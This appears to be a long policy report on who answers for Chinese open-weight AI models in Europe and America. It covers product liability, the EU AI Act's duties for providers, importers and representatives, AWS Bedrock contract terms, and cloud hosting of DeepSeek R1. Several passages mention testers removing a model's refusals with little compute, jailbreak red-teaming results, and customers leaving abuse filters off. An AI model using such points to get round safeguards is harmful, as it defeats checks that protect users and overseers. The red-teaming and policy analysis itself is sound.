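| A local reseller passes her questions to the developer's servers in China | The reseller, probably as importer | The reseller, if access to a model counts as a product and the reseller as a seller |
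| She uses the developer's own app, from an app store | The developer and any EU representative; the store only if it appeared to be the supplier and named no one in time | The developer, if the court has jurisdiction; the store only if a court extends *Bolger* |
| The assistant's mistake costs a company money and injures nobody | No claim under the Directive | Mainly a contract claim, since product liability seldom covers purely financial loss |

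Suing the Shanghai developer as well would probably gain her little. In Germany, it may be liable as the maker of a defective component, unless the open-source exclusion protects it. In the United States, she would have to show that publishing weights worldwide amounts to doing business in her state. Even if she won, she would have to collect the money in China. The cloud company would face the same obstacles if it paid her and then tried to recover the money from the developer, and the public licence under which it downloaded the weights probably would not require the developer to reimburse it.

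## The EU AI Act and models from outside the Union

Product liability compensates people after an injury. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is meant to prevent injuries by setting out what companies must check, document and monitor. It creates no right to compensation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked, shows that the Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are established.

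The Act treats systems and models separately. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose AI model, such as Qwen, can do many tasks and is usually part of a system. The Act takes the roles of importer and distributor for systems from older product law. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the definitions. An importer is someone in the Union who places on the market "an AI system" bearing the name or trademark of a person established outside it. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain, apart from the provider, who makes "an AI system" available. Neither definition mentions models, so a European cloud company that serves Qwen may be an importer in a product liability case and have no such role under the AI Act.

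### Importers and distributors of high-risk systems

Articles 23 and 24 set out the duties of importers and distributors, but only for high-risk systems, whose mistakes can seriously harm someone's safety or rights. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* includes hiring tools, credit scoring and medical devices that contain AI among its examples. The provider of such a system must test it, write technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements) and attach the CE mark, the maker's declaration that its product meets EU rules. The importer confirms that the provider did all this, and the distributor makes a shorter check of the labels and papers. The last two rows of the table cover the only roles that exist for models.

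| Role | Check | Keep | Report | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importer of a high-risk system | The assessment, documentation, CE mark and instructions, and that the foreign provider has a representative | The declaration of conformity, instructions and any certificate, for ten years | Risks, to the provider, its representative and the authorities | Must hold back a system it has reason to think breaks the rules |
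| Distributor of a high-risk system | The CE mark, declaration and instructions, and the names of the provider and importer | Enough to answer the authorities' questions | Risks, to the provider or importer, and to the authorities once it has supplied the system | Must hold back a suspect system, and correct, withdraw or recall one it has supplied, or ensure that another company does |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Its own compliance, and dangerous capabilities if the model poses systemic risk | Technical documentation | Serious incidents, if the model poses systemic risk | Must restrict, withdraw or recall the model if the Commission requires it |
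| Representative of a foreign model provider | That the provider has written the documentation and met its other duties | A copy of the documentation, for ten years | Compliance information on request, and its reasons if it resigns | Must resign if the provider breaks the rules, but cannot stop the model |

An importer must refuse a high-risk AI system if the foreign provider has no authorised representative in the EU, so a provider that ignores the Act cannot lawfully sell through an importer. An importer that accepts the system anyway risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Act does not give anyone the same duty for AI models.

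These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. A company that imports a Chinese hiring tool in the spring of 2027 will therefore have no duty under Article 23 to check the tool's documentation.

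### How a seller becomes the provider

Under Article 25, an importer, distributor or customer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. It also takes them on if it substantially modifies such a system, meaning that the original assessment did not foresee the change and the change affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. The same applies if it puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use, as an employer would by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

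The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still hand over information and give reasonable technical help. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. When a company only rebrands a system, a contract can divide the duties differently. A reseller that puts its own label on a foreign hiring tool has good reason to ask for such a contract, though it will help little if the foreign company doesn't comply with it.

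A "substantial" change is hard to define for software that changes every few weeks. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on this question and on responsibilities along the value chain. If a host replaces the version of Qwen behind a customer's hiring tool with the next one, the tool may rank people differently even though what the customer wrote hasn't changed. Arguably, the host has then modified the system, not the customer.

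### Who answers for a model

For general-purpose models, the Act places nearly all duties on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Under Article 53, the provider must write technical documentation for the authorities, give separate documentation to companies that build the model into their systems, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

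Providers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold for the ordinary duties at about 10²³ FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

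A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative before it places a model on the market. Under Article 54, the AI Office can address the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. This gives the regulator a local contact who holds the documents, but little control over the model. The representative does not run the model and cannot switch it off, and only providers can be fined under the Act for breaking the model rules. If a representative resigns because the provider breaks the law, the provider is left without one, and European hosts can keep serving the model.

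### Placing a model on the market

As under the product liability rules, a model enters the EU market when somebody first supplies it there commercially. The guidelines list many ways to do this, including a download from a public repository, a cloud service, a chatbot on a website, a mobile app and an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A model that Europeans can use through an API is on the EU market wherever it runs, including on servers in China.

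Supplying a model does not make a company its provider. If a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the developer is the provider. The developer is also the provider if it first supplies the model to a European company that builds a product with it. The European company may be the provider of the product, but the developer is responsible for the model.

A developer may supply its model only outside the EU, to a customer there who builds it into an application and sells the application in Europe. The Commission considers that the model has then entered the EU market too, and that the developer is normally its provider. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website about the Act, finds support for this view in the Act's recitals but notes that it has yet to be confirmed in practice.

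The developer can avoid this result by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". Tencent, for example, has published several of its Hunyuan models under a licence that covers the whole world except the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. If a company builds such a model into a system and sells the system in the EU anyway, the Commission regards that company as the provider of the model. The company would then have to document the model's training and publish a summary of the training data. Few companies could do this without the developer's help, which a developer that has excluded the EU is unlikely to give, so the rule probably works as a ban in practice. The rule refers only to companies that build the model into a system, so it is less clear what happens when a host brings an excluded model into the EU and offers it through an API without building it into a system.

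### The one-third test

Many companies train an existing model further before selling it. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens took about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is a third of that, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A firm that trains the whole model on another billion tokens, a fairly large set of company documents, uses 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the threshold.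 The firm would need 10 trillion tokens to reach it.

If the firm neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it, the threshold falls to a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. For the model in this example, the firm would become a provider after training on about 185 billion tokens instead of 10 trillion. A developer that hides how it trained its model can therefore leave its customers with a much lower threshold, although anyone who knows the model's size and roughly how much data it was trained on can estimate the original figure.

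According to the guidelines, few modifications currently meet the test. Cursor's Composer 2 may be one of them. A Cursor employee estimated that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the training. If that refers to computing power, Anysphere used about three times as much as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. Anysphere would then be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU and, as an American company, would need a representative there.

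A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on all the duties for models with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission.

Compute is a poor measure of danger, though. Testers removed most of a Zhipu model's refusals using far less than a third of the compute it takes to train a large model. Such a change could significantly affect the model's risk, so the European Commission could treat whoever made it as a provider under the general test. In its summary for companies, however, the Commission describes the one-third figure as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, and tells developers that most fine-tuning will not count. A firm that relied on the summary would have a reasonable complaint if the Commission later applied the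 general test to it.

### What open-source developers are spared

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities, give documents to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These exemptions do not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

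The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model. The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must also be public. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that meets the licence condition. Kimi K3 almost certainly fails, because the guidelines rule out licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses or once a user grows past a certain size.

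Charging for the model also ends the exemption, but selling optional extras alongside a free version does not. Alibaba can therefore probably sell a premium service based on Qwen and keep the exemption for the free weights. Product liability law is probably stricter on this point. The guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a developer exempt under the Act could still face product liability.

The Act sets no 70-billion-parameter threshold for its systemic-risk rules, contrary to an August article on the Chinese site Huxiu. In it, Zhang Ying (2026) warned Chinese developers that any frontier model of at least that size must meet the rules in full, whether or not it is open. By the rule of thumb above, a 70-billion-parameter model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP only after about 24 trillion tokens of training, though the Commission can also designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.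 Zhang is right more broadly that publishing a leading model's weights does not exempt its developer from any of the Act's obligations.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

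The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to comply with the rules or reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that breaks the rules or refuses one of these demands faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

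*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that after the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters on 11 September that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The power is less direct than his wording suggests. Under Article 93 the Commission addresses its request to the provider, and the penalty for ignoring it is a fine. The article does not let the Commission order an unrelated host to stop serving the model. National authorities can order importers, distributors and others to withdraw an AI system, such as a chatbot, but many other products may use the same model.

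The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office nevertheless moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for model providers, takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have appointed a representative and either signed the code of practice or complied in some other way. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both companies have signed the code and talk to the Commission regularly, so these exchanges are weak evidence of how a developer with no presence in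 Europe would respond.

### Which Chinese developers have signed up

The voluntary code of practice sets out how a provider can meet the model rules. Providers that sign it can expect lighter supervision, while others have to explain their own methods and may receive more requests for information. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as having signed the whole code and xAI as having signed only the chapter on safety and security. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) were not on the list, and neither was Meta. Because signing is voluntary, a missing signature does not prove that a company is breaking the law.

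Chinese developers have also stayed away from a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Zhang found no Chinese model developer among the roughly 190 organisations, including Meta, that had signed it by early August. The only notable signatory with Chinese ownership was the computer maker Lenovo. Zhang thinks these developers face both the cost of complying in Europe and the risk that Beijing will restrict the export of their best models.

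No Chinese developer is publicly known to have appointed a representative under Article 54. This is weak evidence of non-compliance, because the Act does not require anyone to publish an appointment, and a developer whose models all qualify for the open-source exemption does not need a representative. But without a published appointment, a European customer has no easy way to find out whom to contact.

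### Three companies that use Qwen

If a cloud company in Frankfurt serves an unmodified Qwen model through an API, Alibaba is the model's provider because it placed the model on the EU market when it published the weights for download. The cloud company does not have to test the model, keep documents about it or report a serious incident to the AI Office. If the cloud company adds a chat page under its own name, it becomes the provider of an AI system and must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. From December 2027, it will also be subject to Article 25, which requires anyone who supplies a component or service for a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider what information and technical access it will give. A customer building a hiring tool could then insist on such an agreement.

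A firm in Milan fine-tunes the model on insurance documents and sells it to brokers as an assistant for drafting letters. The fine-tuning uses far less than one-third of the compute used to train the original model, so the firm has no duties for the model, but it has the transparency duties of a system provider. Training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests would take about the same amount of compute. To hold the firm responsible for the model in that case, the Commission would have to rely on the general test of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

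If a firm in Lyon uses Alibaba's Qwen model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027 it must manage the tool's risks, keep logs, arrange for human oversight, register the tool in an EU database and report serious incidents. It carries out the conformity assessment itself. Documenting the tool is the hard part, because another company made its main component. If the Qwen model qualifies as open source, Alibaba does not have to supply any documentation beyond what it publishes. The firm can still learn a good deal by testing, for example by submitting thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, but it cannot find out what was in the training data beyond what Alibaba publishes in its summary.

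The duty to make a written agreement also covers Alibaba, at least in theory, because Article 25's exemption for people who publish free and open-source components does not include general-purpose models. The Lyon firm downloaded the weights under a public licence and has never dealt with Alibaba, so it would probably struggle to get a signature. Siemens would find this easier because it is building Qwen into its engineering software through an expanded partnership with Alibaba's cloud business.

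The Lyon firm could complain to the AI Office if it believed Alibaba was breaking the model rules. A national authority investigating the hiring tool could also ask the AI Office for information about the model, as the Future of Life Institute explains. Either route would end in a request to Alibaba. Alibaba would probably answer because it sells cloud services in Europe and could lose business there, but a smaller developer with no European customers might not.

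### A deliberate focus or a hole

There is a good case for putting the model rules on the provider alone. The provider chose the training data, ran the tests and can change the weights for everybody. A host could check that documents exist but could seldom tell whether they were true. Having every host of Kimi K3 check the same files would raise costs and reveal little new. Such duties might also drive small hosts out of the market and leave it to the largest cloud companies. The guidelines start from a similar idea, that model providers have "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain" because the companies that build on their models need to understand them.

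All of this assumes that the provider cooperates. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, appoints no representative and does not answer the Commission's letters. The Commission can download the weights and evaluate the model without help, which it could not do with a closed model. If it finds a serious danger, it can ask the developer to withdraw the model, and then fine the developer. But it may be unable to collect the fine if the developer has no assets in Europe. The model rules do not require European hosts to stop serving the model, or even to ask whether the developer has a representative, whereas an importer would have had to refuse a high-risk system whose provider had not appointed one.

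When a foreign developer enters the EU market and ignores the law, nobody in the EU takes over its duties. The rule on excluded models makes this gap harder to defend as a deliberate choice. If a developer openly keeps its model out of the EU, the Commission passes the provider's duties to the company that brings it in, on the ground that every general-purpose model used in the Union should comply. A European firm is therefore in a better legal position if it builds on a model from a developer that ignores the law than on one from a developer that openly stays out of the EU.

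A modest change to the Act would deal with most of this without asking hosts to judge a model's safety. The Act could bar companies in the EU from serving a model commercially if its provider needs a representative and has none, and require them to stop serving a model once the Commission has ordered its withdrawal. A host could check for a representative in an afternoon if the Commission published a list.

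## What cloud marketplace contracts say about third-party models

When a model from a cloud marketplace costs a business money, the business depends mainly on its contracts to recover the loss. The marketplace usually writes the contract, and a small customer accepts it by clicking a button or using the service.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies different terms to different developers' models on its Bedrock marketplace. One page of these terms, *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, describes Alibaba's Qwen models as "sold by AWS" and Anthropic's Claude models as "sold by Anthropic". AWS runs both on its own computers and bills customers for both. Qwen and Claude customers all accept AWS's general contract. Qwen customers also accept the public licence under which Alibaba released the weights, while Claude customers make a separate contract with Anthropic.

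### Who counts as the seller

AWS is also the seller of the DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi models on Bedrock, and of several American ones, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Cohere, Luma AI, Stability AI and Writer sell their own models there, as Anthropic does. Who sells a model depends on whether its weights are open more than on the developer's nationality. AWS sells the open-weight models itself, while the developer of a closed model can insist on its own terms. The French developer Mistral is an exception, because AWS sells even its closed models, subject to a list of Mistral's conditions.

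The page has no entry for Z.ai, although Bedrock offers that company's GLM models. It also gives no licence for any Kimi model after K2 Thinking or any MiniMax model after M2. The page is undated and probably older than February 2026, when, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026), AWS added Kimi K2.5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.1. AWS's separate page for one of the newer Z.ai models, *GLM 5*, links to that model's licence terms.

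Microsoft similarly divided its Foundry marketplace in 2025 between models it sold directly, including DeepSeek's R1, and those from partners and the wider community.

AWS classes every outside developer's model as "Third-Party Content", even if the model is "sold by AWS". The AWS Customer Agreement (2026), last updated on 1 June, excludes such content from its definition of AWS's services. When a customer uses Qwen through Bedrock, the Bedrock system that receives the question and returns the answer is therefore an AWS service, while the model that generates the answer is third-party content. AWS gives no warranty for either, but it will defend customers against some claims about Bedrock and none about the model.

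### Qwen and Claude compared

The table combines AWS's Customer Agreement with Apache 2.0 (the licence for many Qwen models) and with the 18 August 2025 version of Anthropic's agreement.

| | Qwen on Bedrock | Claude on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | AWS | Anthropic |
| Warranty of quality | None from AWS or Alibaba | None from AWS or Anthropic |
| Liability cap | AWS: what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Alibaba: accepts no liability unless the law requires it | Anthropic: the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. AWS's cap applies to claims against AWS |
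| Indemnity | None for the model or its output | Anthropic covers claims that the service, its training data or its output infringes intellectual property |
| Acceptable use | AWS's policies | AWS's policies, Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported regions |
| Who may suspend service | AWS | AWS or Anthropic |
| Notice of incidents | No promise to warn customers of a flaw in the model | No such promise either; the customer must tell Anthropic if someone compromises its account |
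| Governing law | Depends on the customer's country: Luxembourg for the EU, Japan for Japan, Washington State for the US and South Korea | For claims against Anthropic: Ireland for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK; California elsewhere |

The Claude customer is clearly better off only on indemnity, and it takes on more duties. It must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about its identity and use of the model, warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them, and get approval before reselling the service.

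The last row can produce odd results. A company in Seoul that uses Qwen, a Chinese model, on Bedrock contracts with AWS's Korean subsidiary but must normally take any dispute with AWS to the American Arbitration Association under Washington State law. A Japanese customer with the same complaint would go to the Tokyo District Court.

### What a capped claim is worth

If a travel agency paid $2,000 a month for a model that handles refunds, and the model wrongly approved $400,000 worth, the most the agency could recover would depend on whom it claimed against.

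| Claim against | How the contract sets the cap | Cap for this customer |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Anthropic or Writer | 12 months' fees | $24,000 |
| Stability AI | 12 months' fees or $10,000, whichever is higher | $24,000 |
| Cohere | 6 months' fees or $500, whichever is higher | $12,000 |
| Luma AI | 6 months' fees or $50, whichever is higher | $12,000 |
| Mistral, closed model | 4 months' fees or €10,000, whichever is lower | $8,000 |
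| Mistral, open model | 1 month's fees or €1,000, whichever is lower | €1,000 |

The developers' terms date from between April 2024 and August 2025, except for Mistral's, which carry no date.

The agency may not recover even these amounts. AWS and Anthropic exclude indirect losses and lost profits, so they might argue that the agency cannot recover most of the refunds. Cohere's exclusions extend to personal injury, death and property damage. The agency must also show that the other company broke an obligation, and none of these companies has promised that its model will make the right decision. Where a contract supplies a model "as is", a wrong answer will rarely be a breach.

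The law can sometimes override these limits. For customers in the EU, AWS accepts that its cap does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In its terms for Japan, AWS asks that if a court finds the cap contrary to public policy, any increase be as small as possible. AWS's standard terms also allow for separately negotiated agreements, which a large customer may have.

Caps on damages have a reasonable business case. AWS charges the travel agency the same price per word whether the model writes holiday brochures or approves refunds, and only the agency knows how much money depends on the answer. Without a cap, AWS would have to charge every customer for the riskiest uses or forbid those uses. This argument justifies a cap better than it justifies refusing to promise anything about the model's quality.

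### What an intellectual-property indemnity leaves out

Copyright owners have sued many AI developers over training data and output, so companies that buy AI services often ask for protection against such claims. Under Anthropic's agreement, if a publisher sues a paying customer because Claude reproduced part of a book, Anthropic will defend the case and pay the judgment or an approved settlement, and its liability cap does not apply.

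Suppose a kitchenware shop uses Claude to write its catalogue. If an entry copies a cookery writer's text, Anthropic will normally defend the shop. But if an entry falsely accuses a competitor of selling dangerous knives, the shop must handle the defamation claim itself. Anthropic's indemnity also does not cover injuries to customers caused by wrong instructions, leaks of personal data, regulators' fines or the shop's own lost sales. These are among the more likely harms from a foreign model.

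Anthropic's indemnity also excludes intellectual-property claims that arise from changing the output, combining it with somebody else's technology, or using a patented invention that Claude described. If Claude suggests a brand name that another company owns, the customer must deal with any trademark claim itself. The exclusion for combinations could be important because most businesses use a model inside other software, but it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

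The other developers' indemnities differ. Luma covers claims that its service infringes rights but excludes claims about the images and videos the service produces. Cohere covers copyright claims over output unless somebody has fine-tuned the model. Mistral promises to defend customers against claims over both its models and the models' output, even though AWS is the seller. A developer can therefore still offer its own protection when AWS makes the sale, but somebody has to negotiate it.

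No one offers customers an indemnity for Qwen's output. AWS defends customers against claims over the output of its "Indemnified Generative AI Services", but every service listed in the Service Terms that AWS (2026) published on 11 May was one of Amazon's own models or products. The three services that AWS added in August were also its own, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). AWS's separate indemnity for its services does not cover Qwen, because AWS defines those services to exclude third-party content. Alibaba provides no indemnity under Qwen's Apache 2.0 licence either. A software company that uses Qwen to write code would therefore have to pay for its own defence if the code turned out to copy somebody else's.

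### How AWS watches for misuse

AWS may run automated checks for abuse on any Bedrock model. If it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, it may block the request and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports. AWS may also email customers to ask about suspicious use, and suspend those who do not answer.

AWS applies stricter checks to a few closed models, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out.

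| Model | What AWS keeps for up to 30 days |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and answers, and AWS staff may read those that an automated filter flags |
| OpenAI's closed models | Prompts and answers that an automated filter flags |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | Nothing under these special rules |
| Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, MiniMax and GLM | Nothing under these special rules |

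Google's 60-day retention on Vertex AI, for some of the most capable models, is twice as long.

AWS's stricter checks come partly from the developers. According to AWS's *Data retention*, some developers require human review of prompts and answers as a condition of access to their models. Bedrock rejects a customer's requests to Claude Fable 5 unless the customer first changes a setting to let AWS keep and read its data. Some large customers have an exemption until the end of December 2026, and Anthropic decides who qualifies for exemptions on Claude.

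Alibaba could not demand the same for Qwen, because AWS sells Qwen under a public licence that contains no such condition. AWS therefore most closely monitors the models that their developers still control. This may be sensible if those models are also the most capable, since a criminal can do more with a stronger model. But open-weight models need the host's checks more, because their refusals are easy to remove, and no contract with the developer requires AWS to apply those checks.

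AWS also offers Guardrails, filters that customers can apply to any model to block unwanted topics and remove personal information from answers. A customer can use Guardrails to protect its own users, but they don't stop a customer that intends to misuse the model, because it can leave them off.

Reading individual requests for these checks affects people's privacy much more directly than inspecting a training run, as Ansari points out. Many businesses use Bedrock because they do not want a developer to see their data, and AWS does not share their prompts or answers with the developers. This policy may be fairly new for some models. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that in June AWS began requiring users of certain Anthropic models to consent to the transfer of their content to Anthropic for abuse checks. AWS now says it does the review itself.

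AWS also sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic processes the prompts outside AWS and AWS handles the billing. AWS is a host on Bedrock but close to a reseller on Claude Platform. Which company checks how a business uses Claude may therefore depend on which of the two services the business buys.

### Who warns whom

The contracts cover stolen passwords and unpaid bills in more detail than models that start giving dangerous answers. Under AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS is responsible for incidents in the Bedrock service itself, and customers handle incidents on their own side. The document does not mention flaws in a model or any duty to inform its developer.

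Suppose a hospital supplier finds that a Qwen model on Bedrock invents dosages when it reads certain tables. The supplier can tell AWS, but AWS has not promised to tell Alibaba or the model's other customers. AWS may give a developer information about how customers use its model, excluding prompts and answers, but has no obligation to do so. Alibaba cannot look for the fault itself because developers have no access to the accounts in which AWS runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

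Developers also differ in their power to stop a service. Cohere and Writer can require AWS to cut off a customer in certain circumstances, and Anthropic can suspend a customer if it believes there is an attack or a breach of its policies. Alibaba has no such power over a Qwen customer. If Alibaba discovered a serious flaw, it could publish a warning and a corrected version, but the public licence would not require AWS to withdraw the old one.

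AWS normally gives 12 months' notice before removing an important function that a customer uses, but it can act sooner in an emergency or when the law requires removal. This is useful in an incident, but a business that depends on a foreign model could lose access to it with little warning and have no claim for the disruption.

Other companies may also come between the marketplace and the final customer. The software company Hyland, for example, applies AWS's Service Terms and the developers' model terms to its own customers through its *Additional AI Terms* (2026). AWS also lets its sales partners resell Bedrock. The final customer may have to follow several companies' rules while having a direct contract with only one of them.

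### The case for shared responsibility

AWS calls its division of duties with customers the shared responsibility model. The model comes from cloud security, where AWS protects its buildings, networks and software, while customers protect their passwords and choose their settings. For example, a bank that publishes its password by mistake cannot reasonably blame AWS for a resulting theft.

AWS likewise makes customers responsible for using every AI model lawfully, including models from other developers. It advises against using AI services in hazardous environments or for clinical decisions, and customers who do so are responsible for any liability. Anthropic also leaves its customers to judge whether an answer suits their purpose and whether a person should check it first.

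There is a good argument for making customers responsible for how they use a model. The customer chooses the model, writes its instructions, knows who will use it and decides what to do with its answers. A hotel and a hospital can send Qwen the same question about painkillers, and AWS may be unable to tell which of them will act on the reply without a doctor. The customer can also test the model on the tasks it will be used for, which AWS cannot do for every business on Bedrock.

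However, the comparison with cloud security fails when the fault is in the model. In security, each side can inspect and repair the part it controls. A hidden flaw in Qwen's weights is outside AWS's definition of its own services, and the customer did not create it. Only Alibaba can inspect the training data, and it has no part in the arrangement.

Most customers cannot negotiate a better division of responsibility. AWS can change its Customer Agreement by posting a new version on its website, and customers are responsible for checking for changes. The Service Terms change often, and ConductAtlas had captured 26 versions by October.

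AWS's security blog describes Bedrock's models as "inherently designed with safety mechanisms to prevent harmful outputs". A customer might choose a model partly because of that statement. But under the Customer Agreement, the written contract replaces all earlier statements between the parties, and it contains no promise that the safety mechanisms exist or work.

Shared responsibility is therefore a fair way to decide who should answer for careless use of a model, but not for a defect in it. AWS cannot inspect Alibaba's training data, but it chose to sell Qwen, and it can test the model, keep a record of each version and stop selling it. It could also offer a warranty or indemnity, which Apache 2.0 expressly allows redistributors to sell if they do so on their own responsibility and protect the original developers from the resulting claims. Cost is the likely reason AWS doesn't, since it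 would be insuring a product whose maker owes it nothing.

### People outside the contract

A contract generally binds only those who agree to it. Suppose a chain of gyms builds a training assistant with Qwen on Bedrock, and the assistant gives a member with a heart condition an exercise plan that injures her. The member has an agreement with the gym but none with AWS, so AWS's liability cap, disclaimer of warranties and choice of Washington law do not apply to any claim she has against AWS. Product liability and negligence law determine whether she has one.

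Anthropic's liability cap covers strict product liability claims, but only for liability that arises from its agreement with the customer. AWS accepts that its cap does not apply where the law forbids one, as the EU's Product Liability Directive does for injured people. A contract between AWS and a customer such as a gym also cannot stop a regulator from enforcing the AI Act against either of them.

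A contract can decide who finally pays. Under the Customer Agreement, customers must reimburse AWS for losses from outsiders' claims about their use of its services, and the usual liability cap does not apply. If the injured member sues AWS and wins, AWS can ask the gym to pay the damages and AWS's legal fees. Customers in the EU do not have to reimburse losses that AWS causes through gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

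The gym's promise also protects AWS's "licensors", which arguably include Alibaba, since it licenses Qwen to AWS and everyone else. If so, the gym would have to defend Alibaba against the member's claim, even though Alibaba has promised the gym nothing and may have caused the fault. A court might hesitate to read "licensors" so broadly, but the agreement does not rule out that reading.

Some developers protect AWS in their own contracts too. Luma's customers must defend AWS against claims by third parties about the customers' inputs or outputs, and AWS can enforce this obligation even though it is not a party to the contract. Writer's customers accept that AWS has no liability under their agreement with Writer.

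These promises protect AWS only if the customer can pay. A large hotel group could probably repay AWS after a serious injury, but a small chain of gyms might go bankrupt first. AWS would then bear the loss, with no indemnity from Alibaba to cover it.

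## Chinese open-weight models in American clouds and products

DeepSeek's R1 was the first Chinese AI model that American cloud companies sold widely. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published the model's weights on 20 January 2025. R1 reasoned through problems in steps and came close to the best American models in mathematics and coding. Its licence allowed anyone to run it commercially, so cloud companies could sell access to it without an agreement with DeepSeek.

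Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to Azure AI Foundry, a catalogue that then held more than 1,800 models, before the end of January. AWS let customers deploy R1 through Bedrock from 30 January, and on 10 March it began running the model for them. Google Cloud also "quietly" put R1 on Vertex AI, according to The Stack.

### What the hosts said they had tested

Microsoft said in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The announcement gave no results, so customers could not tell from it what Microsoft had tried or how often R1 had failed. Microsoft turned on a content filter by default, but customers could turn it off.

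When AWS launched DeepSeek-R1 as a managed service, it mentioned no safety tests of its own. Its announcement, *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*, strongly recommended that customers add AWS's Guardrails filters and check the model with AWS's evaluation tools. Thousands of customers had already deployed R1 on Bedrock by then.

A host's filter can greatly reduce some kinds of failure. PointGuard AI, which sells AI security tools, tested R1 on Azure with and without Microsoft's filter. According to its *PointGuard Labs Report*, the filter cut R1's failure rate from 37.6 percent to 5 percent against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and from 14.8 percent to 4 percent for toxic language. But R1's overall risk score fell only from 8.4 to 8.3 out of 10, because it still failed often in other areas. Without the filter, R1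 on Azure behaved much like the copy PointGuard had downloaded from DeepSeek.

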